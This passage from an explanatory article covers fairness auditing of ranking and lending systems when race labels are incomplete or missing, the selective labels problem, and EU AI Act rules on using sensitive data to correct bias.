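*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses weighting to monitor its ranking systems. One team holds the estimated racial probabilities and another holds the ranking results. The first team calculates weighted sums from encrypted results without being able to read them, and the second decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn never stores the probabilities and doesn't use them to assign any member to a single group.

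In one test, a system that recommends items to members showed no statistically significant difference in quality among six racial groups. This is limited evidence of equal treatment. Osoba and colleagues point out that members whose names and addresses suggest no particular group count almost equally towards every group, which pulls measured gaps towards zero. In the last row of the table of lending policies, weighting reduces a gap of 40 points to 6. Osoba and colleagues' confidence intervals also cover only sampling error, not errors in the racial probabilities.

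Methods for certifying violations do not necessarily account for partly known group membership. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (October 2026), for example, controls the risk of wrongly declaring that a gap exceeds an agreed tolerance, but leaves missing group labels to future research.

### When the people without labels are different

One way to learn people's group membership is to ask them, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Statisticians call labels "missing not at random" when the chance that a label is missing depends on its value. About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct for differences between these members and the rest. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to get right, so LinkedIn abandoned the approach.

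A little non-response can undo much of the benefit of a labelled sample. Suppose the auditor contacts 100 approved applicants in each area, 80 reply, and 8 of those 80 belong to the area's smaller group. The other 20 could belong to either group, so the smaller group's share is between 8% and 28%. The known make-up of the areas caps it at 25% in the first area and 16.7% in the second. The gap then lies between 6 and 30 points, before any allowance for sampling error. If the auditor assumes that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did, the estimate is again 16 points, but the auditor can't confirm this assumption from the replies.

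*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tests the effect of missing labels for race, sex and combinations of the two, both when labels are missing at random and when they are not. It compares this effect with the difference between two runs that have complete labels but different random seeds, which gives some idea of whether a change in the reported gap is larger than ordinary noise. The paper also warns that a model may look acceptable for each race and each sex while harming a group defined by both.

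### Groups with disputed or overlapping boundaries

All these methods assume a list of groups, and better statistics will not settle disagreements about what the groups are. LinkedIn uses six categories that the US government set out in 1997, with no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent. A 2024 revision added one, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt the revision. Osoba and colleagues doubt that their method would transfer easily to the European Union, where the relevant distinctions vary by country and include migration status, religion, and Roma or African descent.

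An auditor must also decide how to count people who belong to more than one group. The tax study counted multiracial people as non-Black, following the data it used to estimate race. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 people who identify only with A, 60 of 100 who identify only with B, and 15 of 20 who identify with both. The gap in approval rates is about 14 points if the auditor counts the 20 as members of A, and 22.5 points if the auditor counts them as members of B. An auditor should therefore fix the rule before seeing the results, or report the gap under each reasonable rule.

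Merging categories makes estimates more precise but can hide differences. For one test, LinkedIn combined its six categories into two, according to whether a group had historically faced disadvantage. Comparing every pair of the six groups would have required far more data, but the combined test can't detect unequal treatment of two groups in the same merged category.

### True labels known only for approved people

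Equalized odds has a further problem, because a lender never learns the true labels of the applicants it refuses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it remains even when the auditor knows everyone's group.

The classifier that approves 45 of 60 people who would repay in one group and 15 of 20 in the other has a true positive rate of 75% in both. It also approves 10 people in the first group who would default and 20 in the second. In the first group, the lender sees 45 repaid loans and 45 refusals. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100%, but if all of them would have, it is 50%. In the second group, with 15 repaid loans and 65 refusals, the rate could be anywhere from 19% to 100%. The lender therefore cannot show from its records that the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

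A lender could solve this by granting loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. In the example, such a sample would show that about a third of refused applicants in the first group and 8% in the second would have repaid, which gives the correct rate of 75% for both. The experiment costs money, since most of these borrowers would default. Similarly, the tax authority learns about underreported tax only when it audits a return, but it audits some taxpayers at random. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these random audits to study how other selection rules would have worked.

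Without random approvals, an auditor can examine how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the people missing from the data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) provides a tool that computes bounds on the fairness measure after the user specifies what share of people the sample leaves out and which variables may have influenced selection. Kallus and colleagues also derived bounds on gaps in true positive and true negative rates when groups are unknown, but those bounds require a true label for everyone in the dataset that contains the decisions.

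### Access to sensitive data under EU law

EU data protection law gives special protection to certain categories of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, added an Article 4a to the AI Act that allows the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Act already allowed this for providers of high-risk systems, which include systems for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

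The permission is an exception for cases of strict necessity. Systems newly covered by it also need a possible bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit the re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example through pseudonyms.
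- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition will probably make it hard to justify using real people's sensitive data for a two-run check, because that check can run on invented applicants. There is a stronger case for using real data to measure group rates, because invented applicants cannot show how a classifier treats the real population. Because of the ban on sharing, outside auditors may have to let the company run the calculations and report only the totals. The duty to delete the data may also make it hard to monitor the same system for years.

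Article 4a already applies. The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine data for bias, start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. For the newly covered systems and users, Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that lawmakers keep the exception narrow and strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on July 1 that a separate proposal to amend the General Data Protection Regulation still had to go through the legislative process.
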